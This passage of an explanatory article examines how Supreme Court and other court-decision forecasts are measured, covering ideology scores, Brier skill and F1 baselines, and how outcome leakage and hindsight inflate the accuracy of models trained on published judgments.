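The other simple explanation is that justices vote for the results they prefer, which political scientists call the attitudinal model. Yates and Coggins, in *The Intersection of Judicial Attitudes and Litigant Selection Theories*, describe it as seemingly at odds with Priest and Klein, who trace results to the litigants' choices. For forecasting, the two ideas are compatible because selection affects which cases the Court hears, and ideology affects how the justices divide over them.

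The standard measure of ideology comes from Martin and Quinn, two members of the team behind the 2002 forecasting contest. They give each justice a position on a left–right scale for every term since 1937. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the justices take the place of the students and the cases take the place of the questions. The model can be written as

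P(justice votes to reverse) = Φ(*a* + *b* × *θ*)

where *θ* is the justice's position that term, with higher values more conservative. The case has two numbers of its own: *a* is its general pull toward reversal, and *b* describes how strongly, and in which direction, it divides left from right. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability. In an invented case with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, a liberal justice at −1.5 has a 16% chance of voting to reverse, a moderate at 0.5 has a 73% chance, and a conservative at 2 has a 96% chance.

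A program estimates all of these numbers together by finding values that make the recorded votes likely. Justices who often vote together get similar scores. Legalytics' *Measuring the Justices* explains that the information comes from non-unanimous cases, since a 9–0 vote doesn't separate the justices. In the model, each justice also starts a term near the previous term's position, so the scores drift gradually instead of jumping.

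A forecaster cannot predict a vote from a score alone, because nobody knows *a* and *b* for a case until the justices have voted. The forecaster has to guess which result is conservative, usually from the direction of the lower court's ruling, and then predict that conservative justices will vote to reverse liberal rulings and liberal justices conservative ones.

The scores are also an easy source of leakage. The 2024-term scores use the 2025 release of the Supreme Court Database, according to the data page for Martin-Quinn scores (2025), and that release contains the votes cast that term. A forecast of 2024-term votes that uses these scores is therefore partly based on the votes it is supposed to predict. Using the 2023 scores from the same file reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the model links neighboring terms, so a justice's 2024 votes also shift the 2023 estimate.

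The safe choice is a file of ideology scores published before the forecast date. Older files still exist, including a set of Martin-Quinn scores built on the 2021 version of the database. The leak from later votes is probably small for Justice Thomas, who has decades of earlier votes, and larger for Justice Jackson, who joined the Court in 2022.

Ideology explains less about who wins than news coverage might suggest. Truscott and Feldman found that 42% of decisions in October Term 2024 were unanimous. All three liberal justices dissented together in 15% of cases, and three or more conservatives dissented in another 15%. KION reported that the Court decided 25 cases unanimously the next term, just under 44% of its argued appeals.

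The most ideological justices are not always the easiest to predict. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 86% of the votes of Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, but only 70% of Justice Thomas's and 67% of Justice Alito's. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted under a law against false statements to bank regulators, although his statements may have been only misleading. The model predicted that Thomas and Alito would vote to uphold the conviction, and Stiglitz suspects that it relied on their usual skepticism toward criminal defendants. They joined a unanimous reversal based on the statute's wording, which prohibits "false" statements but does not mention "misleading" ones.

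### Simple rules against signals from the bench

Feldman's July 2026 analysis of OT2025 compares these explanations on the same 56 signed decisions, which include 495 individual votes. It tests several measures of oral argument, including how many words and speaking turns the justices directed at each side, and whether a justice questioned one side more than that justice normally does. It then compares these measures with Martin-Quinn scores, with models that combine ideology and argument, and with the rule of always picking the petitioner. Feldman says petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time.

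Only paying subscribers can see the scores for each method, but the public part of the article gives examples of how signals from oral argument can succeed or fail at predicting decisions. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, on the Voting Rights Act, questions from the conservative justices pointed to the eventual result. In *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, observers correctly expected the government to lose but could not easily foresee which justices would join the majority. A model based on oral argument might predict the winner of that case correctly but get several votes wrong.

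Feldman treats votes and winners as separate targets, partly because always predicting that the petitioner wins can get many winners right while explaining almost nothing about how individual justices behave. A fair comparison also needs ideology scores from OT2024 or earlier, because the provisional OT2025 scores in Epstein, Martin and Nelson's *Provisional Data Report* reflect the votes a forecaster would be trying to predict.

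### Measuring improvement with a skill score

The skill score measures how much better a model's probabilities are than those of a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A perfect model scores 1, or 100%. A model no better than the reference scores zero, and a worse one has a negative score. Everything depends on the reference. If a share *r* of votes are to reverse and a forecaster gives every vote the same probability *c*, the Brier score is

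*r*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *r*)*c*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*c* − *r*)²

The first term on the right depends only on how evenly the votes split. The second is the penalty for choosing a constant other than the true rate, and it is largest for a forecaster who is certain. The table applies the formula to a court term in which 65% of votes were to reverse, and compares each constant forecast with Stiglitz's model, which has a Brier score of 0.17 on votes.

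| Constant forecast of reversal | Its Brier score | Skill of a model that scores 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 32% |
| 57% | 0.23 | 27% |
| 65% | 0.23 | 25% |

Stiglitz uses the 100% forecast as the benchmark, which even a forecaster who answers 50% every time would beat. The model's skill against the 65% forecast is about half its skill against that benchmark. Nobody knew the 65% figure before the term ended, but a forecaster could have used the 57% in the table, which is the share of votes to reverse that Katz and colleagues found over the 35 terms to 2015, and done almost as well.

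The model's improvement on the base rate is smaller for case outcomes. In a term with only 56 cases, its Brier score was 0.16, while a constant forecast of 73%, the share of cases reversed, would have scored about 0.20. This gives the model a skill score of roughly 18%.

Stiglitz also describes the vote-level score of 0.17 as close to the benchmark for "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. This comparison is not very informative, because those forecasters answered different questions. A score of 0.17 would be poor on questions where predicting the base rate alone scores 0.10.

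### How F1 exposes a model that rarely predicts "affirm"

When most cases end in reversal, a model can be accurate while missing nearly every affirmance. The F1 score makes this visible by scoring each outcome separately. For affirmances, precision is the share of the model's "affirm" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of actual affirmances that it found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

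An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "affirm" and "reverse", so the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. The table compares Stiglitz's results for the 56 cases of OT2024, 15 of which were affirmances, with those of two rules that ignore the cases.

| Forecaster | Affirmances found | Reversals wrongly called "affirm" | Accuracy | F1, affirm | F1, reverse | Macro F1 |
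|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 7 of 15 | 2 | 82% | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Model without oral argument | 3 of 15 | 4 | 71% | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Always "reverse" | 0 of 15 | 0 | 73% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Always "affirm" | 15 of 15 | 41 | 27% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.21 |

The rule "always reverse" has reasonable accuracy, but its F1 for affirmances is zero because it never predicts one. The model without oral argument correctly predicted three affirmances but also predicted affirmance in four cases that were reversed, so it got one fewer case right than the rule.

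F1 can also make a model look better than it is, so it needs a reference forecast just as much as the Brier score does. The version without oral argument has a much better macro F1 than "always reverse", 0.55 against 0.42, although it got fewer cases right. Labeling 15 of the 56 cases as affirmances at random would give an expected F1 of about 0.27 for affirmances, the same as this model's, and a macro F1 of about 0.50. The F1 for a single outcome is even easier to inflate, since "always affirm" gets 0.42 for affirmances.

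### Where knowledge of a case would show

Relying on a base rate is sound forecasting. Most rulings the Supreme Court reviews are reversed, so a lawyer defending one should expect to lose unless there is good evidence otherwise. Stiglitz found that the model tends to predict "reverse" when it has little other information, and calls this sensible. A forecaster who abandons the base rate on weak evidence will usually do worse, as the version without oral argument did.

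A forecast based only on the base rate is the same for every client, so it cannot show that a model has understood a dispute. A high score in a term full of reversals cannot show this either, because a model could get one by predicting reversal every time. Cases in which the simple rules fail or make no prediction provide better evidence.

Affirmances are the clearest example, since "always reverse" misses all of them. Unanimous affirmances are even harder to predict because ideology does not help either. Stiglitz lists six of these in OT2024 and reports that the model predicted only one. But the article's table of accuracy by vote margin implies just three errors in all 23 unanimous cases, so the model may have predicted three of the six. The model missed *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas*, a case about a revoked visa petition, which the justices decided on the narrow ground that courts had no power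 to review the revocation.

Cases with unusual coalitions test whether a model's accuracy depends on more than the left–right order of the justices. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted eight of nine 6–3 cases, many of which followed the familiar ideological split, but only six of ten 7–2 cases. It also missed both 5–4 affirmances: *Perttu v. Richards*, on prisoners' right to a jury trial, and *Medical Marijuana v. Horn*, on damages under an anti-racketeering law. At least three conservative justices dissented in each, according to Truscott and Feldman.

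Nobody can identify these groups until the Court has ruled, and a model could score perfectly on affirmances by predicting "affirm" every time. A fairer test uses the cases in which the model departs from the base rate, because those are known on the forecast date. Stiglitz's full model predicted "affirm" nine times and was right seven times. Nine cases drawn at random from that term would have included two or three affirmances on average, and fewer than one in a thousand such draws would have included seven or more. Those nine predictions are better evidence of knowledge about particular cases than the 82% headline figure. Without oral argument, the model predicted "affirm" seven times and was right three times, compared with about two expected by chance.

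## Outcome clues in the court's own written judgment

A correct prediction in a difficult case is evidence of knowledge about that case only if the model's input did not contain the answer. This condition is especially hard to meet for text-based models, because the easiest text to obtain about a decided case is the judgment itself. Many courts publish their judgments in bulk, while the parties' filings are often confidential or hard to collect. Researchers therefore cut out the part of a judgment that announces the result and have a model predict the result from the rest.

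### Predicting human rights rulings from the rulings themselves

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) is an influential early example. The court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The task was to predict whether it had found a violation of Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) or Article 8 (private and family life). The team chose 584 cases, with violations making up half of those under each article, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

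The court's judgments follow a fixed order: the procedure, the circumstances of the case, the relevant national law, the parties' arguments, the court's legal reasons, and finally the operative provisions, which contain the result. Aletras and colleagues deleted the operative provisions and tested how well they could predict the outcome from the remaining sections.

Their program counted phrases of one to four words and kept the 2,000 most frequent. It also grouped phrases that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics". A linear support vector machine learned a positive or negative weight for each phrase or topic. To classify a case, it multiplied each weight by the frequency of that phrase or topic in the text, added up the results, and predicted a violation if the total was high enough. The team measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation, so the model could train on cases decided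 after the ones it was tested on, as in the study by Kaufman and colleagues.

| Input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances of the case | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Both | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

The 79% became the headline result. Its main weakness, which Aletras and colleagues acknowledged, is that they used published judgments as a "(crude) proxy" for the parties' applications and briefs, which they could not access. The figure applies to pending cases only if the two kinds of text are similar enough, and they called for more evidence on that point. They also acknowledged that the court writes its own account of the facts and might shape it to fit the outcome. They thought this risk was limited because the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to appear impartial,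 and the parties rarely dispute its account. These arguments are reasonable, but the study did not test them.

The results also suggest that the models used more than the facts of each dispute. Models using only the procedure section were 73% accurate, although it contains little beyond the applicant's details and the steps the case went through, up to the day of the judgment. A model might learn from this section that the court often rules against certain countries, which a forecaster could also know. But it might also learn from how the court handled the case, which a forecaster could not know when the applicant filed it.

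The 79% accuracy may also depend partly on text from the court's reasoning. One of the most predictive topics for Article 8 includes the phrases "prevention disorder crime" and "law democratic society". These come from the Convention's list of grounds on which a state may interfere with private life. The court usually quotes that list in the legal discussion of its judgments.

Aletras and colleagues found that the section on legal arguments and reasons predicted outcomes least accurately, at 62%. They took this as modest support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case rather than to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. The researchers explain that it is missing when the court declares a complaint inadmissible, which counts as "no violation". That can account for at most 292 of the 360, because only 292 cases in the balanced sample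 ended without a violation. With so much of the text missing, the comparison between facts and law is weak evidence about how judges decide. A missing section can also be a clue to the outcome, if the court leaves it out more often in cases that the applicant loses.

Even a perfect model of these cases would predict only part of what an applicant wants to know. In 2015, the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits, so for most applicants the main uncertainty was whether the court would fully consider their complaint.

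### Identifying, categorizing and forecasting

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish three tasks that researchers had often grouped together as "prediction":

- **Outcome identification** means finding the result in a judgment that states it.
- **Outcome-based categorization** means sorting finished judgments by result, using text that no longer states the result.
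- **Outcome forecasting** means predicting a decision that the court has not yet made, using only material that already exists.

The same algorithm can do all three tasks. Which one a study performs depends on when someone wrote the input text and what they knew at the time. Aletras and colleagues did categorization, because they removed the result but kept text that the court had written after deciding the case.

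Identification can save a researcher months of work by extracting the outcomes of 30,000 cases from the judgments. Categorization can show which facts tend to accompany which results. But high accuracy on either task is weak evidence that a model could advise someone whose case is still pending.

By a similar standard, only 12 of the 171 papers in Medvedeva and McBride's 2023 review forecast court decisions. Kapoor and colleagues treat the problem in the others as leakage, which they say affects hundreds of papers across the sciences. They suggest that it occurs because researchers do not know their legal data well enough and do not adequately filter out information about the verdict. They also note that accuracy is much lower in the few papers that forecast decisions.

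They oversimplify the problem, however, by writing that the papers use text that contains the verdict, which would make the task identification. Many studies, like that of Aletras and colleagues, remove the verdict and use the court's statement of the facts, and the review is mostly concerned with these. The two problems need different remedies. A researcher can delete a sentence that announces the result, but undoing the court's choice of which facts to include is much harder.

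A judgment can also be legitimate input when predicting a later decision. Kapoor and colleagues describe a tool at the US Social Security Administration that checks rulings on benefit claims for errors that could lead to a successful appeal, such as failing to address a medical condition the claimant raised. The ruling is written before any appeal, so the tool has no access to its outcome. A lower court's opinion is legitimate input to a Supreme Court forecast for the same reason.

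### Giveaway phrases in employment cases

The UK Employment Tribunal hears disputes between workers and employers over matters such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. It publishes its judgments, but researchers can rarely obtain the workers' claim forms or the employers' response forms. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses these judgments to measure how much clues about the outcome improve a model's predictions. Shortcut learning means getting the right answer from a clue that has little to do with the intended task.

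The team used 13,253 judgments containing 33,158 separate claims. For each claim, the language model DeepSeek extracted a short description from the judgment, such as "discrimination due to age". The team combined this with a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words or word fragments long, that a language model had written for an earlier project. That model's instructions were designed to keep the outcome out of the summaries.

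The models had to predict whether the worker won, lost, or got some other result, such as an order to provide more evidence. Workers won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. "Lost" includes claims that the worker withdrew or settled, even if the settlement was generous.

The team also used DeepSeek to label the outcomes of 32,030 training claims from the judgments, which is a sensible use of outcome identification. A legal expert labeled the other 1,128 claims, used for testing, by hand. Two law PhD students who specialize in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same short texts the models used. They also marked any text that revealed the outcome, for example by mentioning that the tribunal had struck out a claim.

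At least one of the students marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%) as leaking the outcome, so the instruction to omit outcomes often failed. The true share could be higher, because the students' written guidance asked them to mark outcomes that the text stated explicitly, and they may have left subtler hints unmarked. It could also be lower, because the count includes claims that only one student considered a leak.

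The best model that the team analyzed in detail used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. It scored each phrase in every text, with higher scores for phrases that were frequent in that text and lower scores for phrases that were common across all texts. A linear classifier then combined these scores in a weighted sum. The model's macro F1 across the three outcomes was 62.3 out of 100, compared with about 22 for always predicting a loss.

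The law students scored only about 51. Watson and colleagues write that all of their models beat this figure, but DeepSeek scored 47 with no examples to learn from and 54 with five. The researchers warn against treating the best models' lead over the students as superior legal reasoning. The phrase model had learned from more than 32,000 labeled claims, so it could pick up how often each type of claim succeeds and which phrases tend to accompany a win.

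All but one of the trained models did better on the claims that the students had marked as leaking. The exception, a model that used single words, did about one point worse on them. This makes sense because the clue is often in a combination of words, and "was", "unfairly" and "dismissed" reveal much less separately than together. Still, the marked claims might be easier for other reasons, so the team tested the effect of the phrases directly.

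Without seeing the phrase model's weights, DeepSeek flagged 200 of the 5,000 phrases (4%) as plausibly revealing the outcome, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". Some of these had unusually large weights in the phrase model. The team then ran three experiments, which the table compares with the original model.

| Phrases used in training | Phrases used in testing | Macro F1 |
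|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.9 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.6 |

The model restricted to the 200 flagged phrases did better than the law students and came within about six points of the full model. So a short list of phrases is enough to get a respectable score, but this doesn't show that the full model depended on them. When the team masked the same phrases in the test texts only, the full model lost 1.4 points.

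### Why the retrained model did almost as well

The score of 61.6 is the strongest evidence for continuing to use judgments as data. The model that scored 60.9 had learned to rely on the flagged phrases and was then tested without them. Retraining let the model rely on other phrases instead, and it recovered about half of the loss. If the flagged phrases accounted for most of the model's accuracy, a model trained without them should have scored much lower. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments contain useful information besides the giveaways, and that researchers can keep using judgments if they check for and remove leaks.

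This defense requires the list of 200 phrases to be reasonably complete, but there is little evidence that it is. A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases without knowing how DeepSeek had classified them. They agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, while chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Watson and colleagues argue that the list does not need to be precise as long as it covers the strongest clues. That standard is fair for showing that leaks can drive predictions, but much weaker for showing that a model works without them.

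If even 5% of the 4,800 unflagged phrases reveal outcomes, 240 leaking phrases remain, more than the team removed. The check included only ten phrases that DeepSeek had classified as harmless, too few to rule this out. The same information can also appear in different words, so masking "claimant failed to" has little effect if "claimant did not" remains and points to the same result.

There are also errors in the other direction, where a flagged phrase doesn't necessarily reveal the outcome. The phrase "unauthorised deduction from" has a large weight toward a win, but it is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. A worker would normally use it when filing the claim, long before any ruling. If wage claims succeed more often than other claims, a model that relies on this phrase is using an ordinary base rate. Another flagged phrase, "claimant failed to", could introduce either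 a finding by the tribunal or a background fact, such as the worker's failure to attend a meeting with the employer.

A rough calculation suggests that the flagged phrases contain more information than the leaks the students noticed. If the marked claims have the usual mix of outcomes, a model that predicted all of them correctly and guessed "loss" for every other claim would have a macro F1 of about 51. The model that used only the flagged phrases scored 56.1, so the phrases probably also helped it predict claims that neither student had marked. Some of that help may have come from clues the students missed, and some from legitimate information such as the type of claim. The 56.1 is therefore not a clean measure of leakage, nor is the 61.6 a clean measure of performance without it.

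The differences are also small for a test of this size. The retrained model scores 0.7 points below the original, equivalent to a handful of the 1,128 claims. Claims from the same judgment are related, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,128. The results are consistent with either no loss from removing the phrases or a loss of a few points.

The most basic limitation is that every phrase came from a finished judgment. The tribunal chose which facts to include after it had decided the case, and a language model then condensed its account to a few sentences. Deleting phrases cannot reverse those choices. To test how well a model forecasts, researchers would need to give it documents from before the ruling. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues set out to do this for the European Court of Human Rights in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*.

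### When the document contains the label

Clues also affect tests that ask for other information about a judgment. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested language models on decisions from the public court registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The registries publish each decision with details such as the type of court, the form of the document and the subject of the case. A benchmark can use these details as labels, so nobody has to annotate the decisions by hand. But a decision of France's highest ordinary court, the Cour de cassation, opens with the court's name, so a model can find the type of court without understanding the rest of the document.

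Ovcharov first tested a simple word search that looks for the possible answers in the first 1,500 characters of the text and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common answer if it finds none. In six of the tests, the search did better than always giving the most common answer. For these six, Ovcharov replaced the names of the possible answers, including their grammatical variants, with a mask. Nine language models then answered the same questions about the masked documents.

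| Test | Most common answer | Word search | Word search, masked | Nine models | Nine models, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document form | 50% | 96% | 51% | 99–100% | 52–100% |
| French court type | 33% | 84% | 33% | 99–100% | 92–100% |
| Polish document form | 33% | 66% | 33% | 67–74% | 57–71% |
| Czech document form | 50% | 56% | 46% | 58–96% | 45–91% |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 49% | 25% | 73–99% | 50–96% |
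| French document form | 21% | 45% | 17% | 54–78% | 31–75% |

After masking, the word search did no better in any test than always giving the most common answer, so masking removed the names as intended. It also reduced accuracy by a statistically significant amount in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and test. The largest drop was in the Dutch test, which asks whether a document is a court ruling or an advisory opinion. Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, fell from 99.8% accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance.

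Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception. Its only significant loss was 4.2 percentage points in the Czech test, and its accuracy in the Dutch test hardly changed. This does not mean that it analyzed the legal content, because the masked Dutch documents still named the office of the Procurator General, which issues all of the advisory opinions. Ovcharov attributes the remaining accuracy in the Dutch test to this name, and treats masked scores as an upper limit on what a model can do beyond looking up the answer.

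The French and Polish results show that a word search alone cannot reveal how a model reached its answers. In the French test of court type, the search was right 84% of the time, but the typical language model lost only about one point when the names were removed, so the models could evidently find the answer in other ways. In the Polish test, the models did barely better than the search on the original documents and seemed to be doing the same thing. But when the names were masked, the search fell to 33% while the models stayed between 57% and 71%. The Employment Tribunal result needs the same caution, because a list of phrases can predict many outcomes even if the full model relies mostly on something else.

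Leakage can also make weak models look as good as strong ones. In the original Dutch test, all nine models scored within one point of each other, but after masking, the gap between the best and worst was nearly 48 points. Claude Sonnet 5 was the sole top scorer in only one of the six original tests, but had the highest accuracy in five of the six masked ones.

Some leaks come from text that the court didn't write, so a researcher who checks only the court's own words will miss them. The Lithuanian documents originally included a header from the registry's website that listed the type and subject of each case. With the header, the word search identified the case type 75% of the time. Ovcharov later removed the header, which reduced the figure to 49%, and reran the Lithuanian tests.

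These six tests concern the type of court or case and the form of the document. Only one test covered outcomes. It used 810 French decisions, mostly from the Cour de cassation, and gave the models the facts section without the ruling. There were seven possible results, and the word search did no better than always choosing the most common one, which was right 32% of the time. The nine models scored between 27% and 44%, and three of them did worse than always choosing the most common result. Ovcharov points out that the Cour de cassation reviews how lower courts applied the law rather than the facts, so the facts section may be a poor guide to its decisions. The scores also don't measure forecasting, because the facts sections come from decisions that the courts had already made.

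## Hindsight in case summaries, and prediction from earlier documents

Even if a case summary written after the ruling contains no giveaway phrases, its writer knew the outcome. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias.

### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Participants read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different one of four possible outcomes as true, so three of these groups read something false. All participants then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

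| Outcome of the war | Estimate by the group with no outcome | Estimate by the group that read this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated this with other events and groups of students. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

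Some increase may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. But in a second experiment, Fischhoff told participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, participants guessed what students who had not been told the outcome had answered, and overestimated by 8.7 points. Hindsight could bias a dataset in the same way if someone who knows a case's outcome is asked to summarize the case without it.

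FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* page lists three replications of the 1975 paper. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but two from 2024 and 2025 did not. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers on the subject and cites demonstrations in medical diagnosis and labor disputes. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular setting is uncertain.

The most relevant result for court data concerns the facts themselves. Fischhoff asked participants to rate how much each of the passage's twelve facts mattered to the outcome. Suppose an editor had to shorten the passage and kept only the four facts that a group rated highest:

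| Outcome the group read | The four facts it rated most relevant |
|---|---|
| None | The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000; the British governor-general decided to deal with them for good; one British commander avoided the minor defeats; the Gurkhas were brave and knew how to use the terrain |
| British victory | British officers learned caution after sharp reverses; the enemy was hard to find in the mountains; the troops suffered from heat and cold; the Gurkhas would not give up their claims to land |
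| Gurkha victory | The campaign was not glorious; the troops suffered from heat and cold; the Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000; they had been raiding the Bengal frontier |

Every fact in the table comes from the same passage, and none states who won. Yet the summary based on a British victory shares no facts with the one by people who did not know the outcome. Each group had only about 16 people, so the exact rankings are noisy, but the effect of the outcome on the ratings was statistically significant. A program trained on thousands of such summaries could learn that "learned caution" tends to precede a victory.

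### How a result shapes the statement of facts

Judges have a stronger reason than Fischhoff's students to favor some facts over others, because they have to justify their decisions. *Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) reports the criticism that the facts in published opinions are a highly selective summary of the record, tailored to fit the decision.

Soh (2024), in *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference*, expresses the problem as a formula. The text of a decision is

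*D* = *t*(*Y*, *X*, *W*, *J*)

where *Y* is the outcome, *X* the legal factors, *W* other influences such as the judge's politics, *J* the judge's writing style, and *t* the process of writing. A program that predicts the outcome from the decision computes *g*(*D*), which is *g*(*t*(*Y*, *X*, *W*, *J*)). The outcome is therefore one of its own predictors. Deleting the section that announces the result removes only part of *Y*, because the writer may also have arranged the "case facts" to favor that result.

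*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese lease dispute in which a landlord sued a restaurant for unpaid rent and fees. One question was whether the restaurant had moved out by the end of May 2023 or still owed rent for June.

| Source | Treatment of the move |
|---|---|
| Landlord's evidence | The lease and a closure request, offered as proof that the tenant had not moved out by 7 July |
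| Tenant's evidence | A closure application and a chat record, offered as proof that the restaurant closed on 31 May |
| Facts in the judgment | The tenant sent a closure application giving 31 May as the move-out date; the landlord sent its request for closure on 7 July, and the tenant received it on 14 July |

According to the tenant, the restaurant closed on 31 May. The judgment describes 31 May as a date the tenant had written in an application, and puts the landlord's request more than a month later. A reader of the third row would probably guess that the tenant had stayed into June, even though the row doesn't state who won. The judge found exactly that and awarded about 35,750 of the 142,000 yuan claimed. The judge may have had good reasons for describing the events this way, but neither party could have given this version to a forecasting model before the ruling.

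### When Oyez summaries were written

Editors and students also write case summaries, and whether they know the outcome depends on when they write. *JUSTICE* (Alsayed, Syed and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset for predicting Supreme Court decisions from summaries on Oyez, a free website about the Court. The paper describes these summaries as the "absolute, neutral facts of the case written by the court clerk".

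That description misidentifies the writer. Oyez offers plain-English summaries for the public and belongs to Cornell's Legal Information Institute, the legal publisher Justia and Chicago-Kent College of Law, according to DePauw University's *Oyez Project* guide. When the Institute became a co-owner, it approached returning Chicago-Kent students about creating the page for each case in the new term, according to an announcement reproduced by infoDOCKET.

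This suggests that recent pages are often created before the Court rules. But the facts section may still change afterward, when someone adds the result and the Court's reasoning to the same page. Oyez covers arguments recorded since 1955, decades before the web existed, so its writers must have summarized the older cases long after the rulings. JUSTICE records the term of each case but not when its summary was written or last edited, so a user cannot separate summaries written before the ruling from those written after it. For a recent case, a user could compare the current facts section with a copy of the page archived before the ruling.

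The accuracy reported for JUSTICE cannot show whether its summaries leak the outcome. The petitioner won in 2,114 of the 2,384 usable cases, or 89%, which is far above the Court's usual reversal rate and suggests that the filtering or labeling distorted the sample. To balance the data, Alsayed and colleagues used software to make reworded copies of the cases that respondents won. They then duplicated every case with the parties' names swapped, which produced 6,928 entries, and set aside 20% for testing. Versions of the same case could therefore appear in both the training and the test data.

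A vote among seven models was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The team justified swapping the parties' positions by saying that position has no bearing on the result. But position strongly predicted the result in their original data, where always picking the petitioner would have been right in 89% of cases. The 62% measures performance on an artificial task and is weak evidence about forecasting or hindsight.

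### Choosing cases, questions and prompts afterward

Researchers can introduce hindsight through their choice of cases, even when every document predates the ruling. Tippett and colleagues collected 864 employment lawsuits but tested their models on only 444. They left out cases without a full set of briefs, which does not introduce hindsight. But they also left out cases in which the judge granted a request in part, and a lawyer preparing for a hearing does not know whether the ruling will be partial. The team acknowledges that this choice tilts the sample toward employers.

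The wording of a question can have the same effect. Someone writing a question about *Learning Resources* today knows that the case was dismissed for lack of jurisdiction and can ask about jurisdiction separately. A forecaster in 2025 might have asked only whether the tariffs were legal.

Picking the prompt that scores best inflates measured accuracy, which is a less visible problem. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on the 56 decided cases of one term, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score nearly 80% on average by luck alone. Real prompts make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the researcher can eliminate it only by using other cases to pick the prompt.

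### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues studied pending applications to the European Court of Human Rights and measured how much the choice of document matters. The court sends roughly 15–20% of applications to the government concerned for a response. It publishes a summary of the applicant's account with its questions for the government, often years before ruling. In a Hungarian case from 2014, one question was whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment.

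The team matched these documents to the later decisions and trained three models to predict whether the court would find any violation. It trained each model twice on the same cases, once with the early document and once with the facts section of the final judgment. One model was a support vector machine like that of Aletras and colleagues, and the other two used BERT, an early language model. All tests used a chronological split. The table shows the range of macro F1 scores across the three models.

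| Year of judgment | Test cases | Early document | Facts from the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 447 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 2017 | 503 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.78–0.84 |
| 2018 | 519 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.78–0.86 |
| 2019 | 540 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.79–0.92 |
| 2020 | 509 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.56–0.62 |

For 2019, the best model using judgments was 92% accurate, and the best model using early documents was 67% accurate. Always predicting a violation would have been right 58% of the time, so the honest forecasts, made from early documents, improved on the base rate by nine percentage points, compared with 34 for the model using judgments. The BERT models did better than the simpler model on judgments in those first four years, but had no consistent advantage on early documents.

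The results for 2020 do not fit this pattern. Models using the early documents did only slightly worse than before, but models using the judgments lost their advantage. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length, vocabulary and countries of the cases and found no explanation. The support vector machine predicted "no violation" in about 340 of the 509 judgments, twice the true number. Such a sudden failure suggests that the models relied on some feature of the text that changed in 2020, although nobody has identified it. The models using the early documents were 60–65% accurate that year, below the 67% that always predicting a violation would have achieved.

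### Lawyers' briefs

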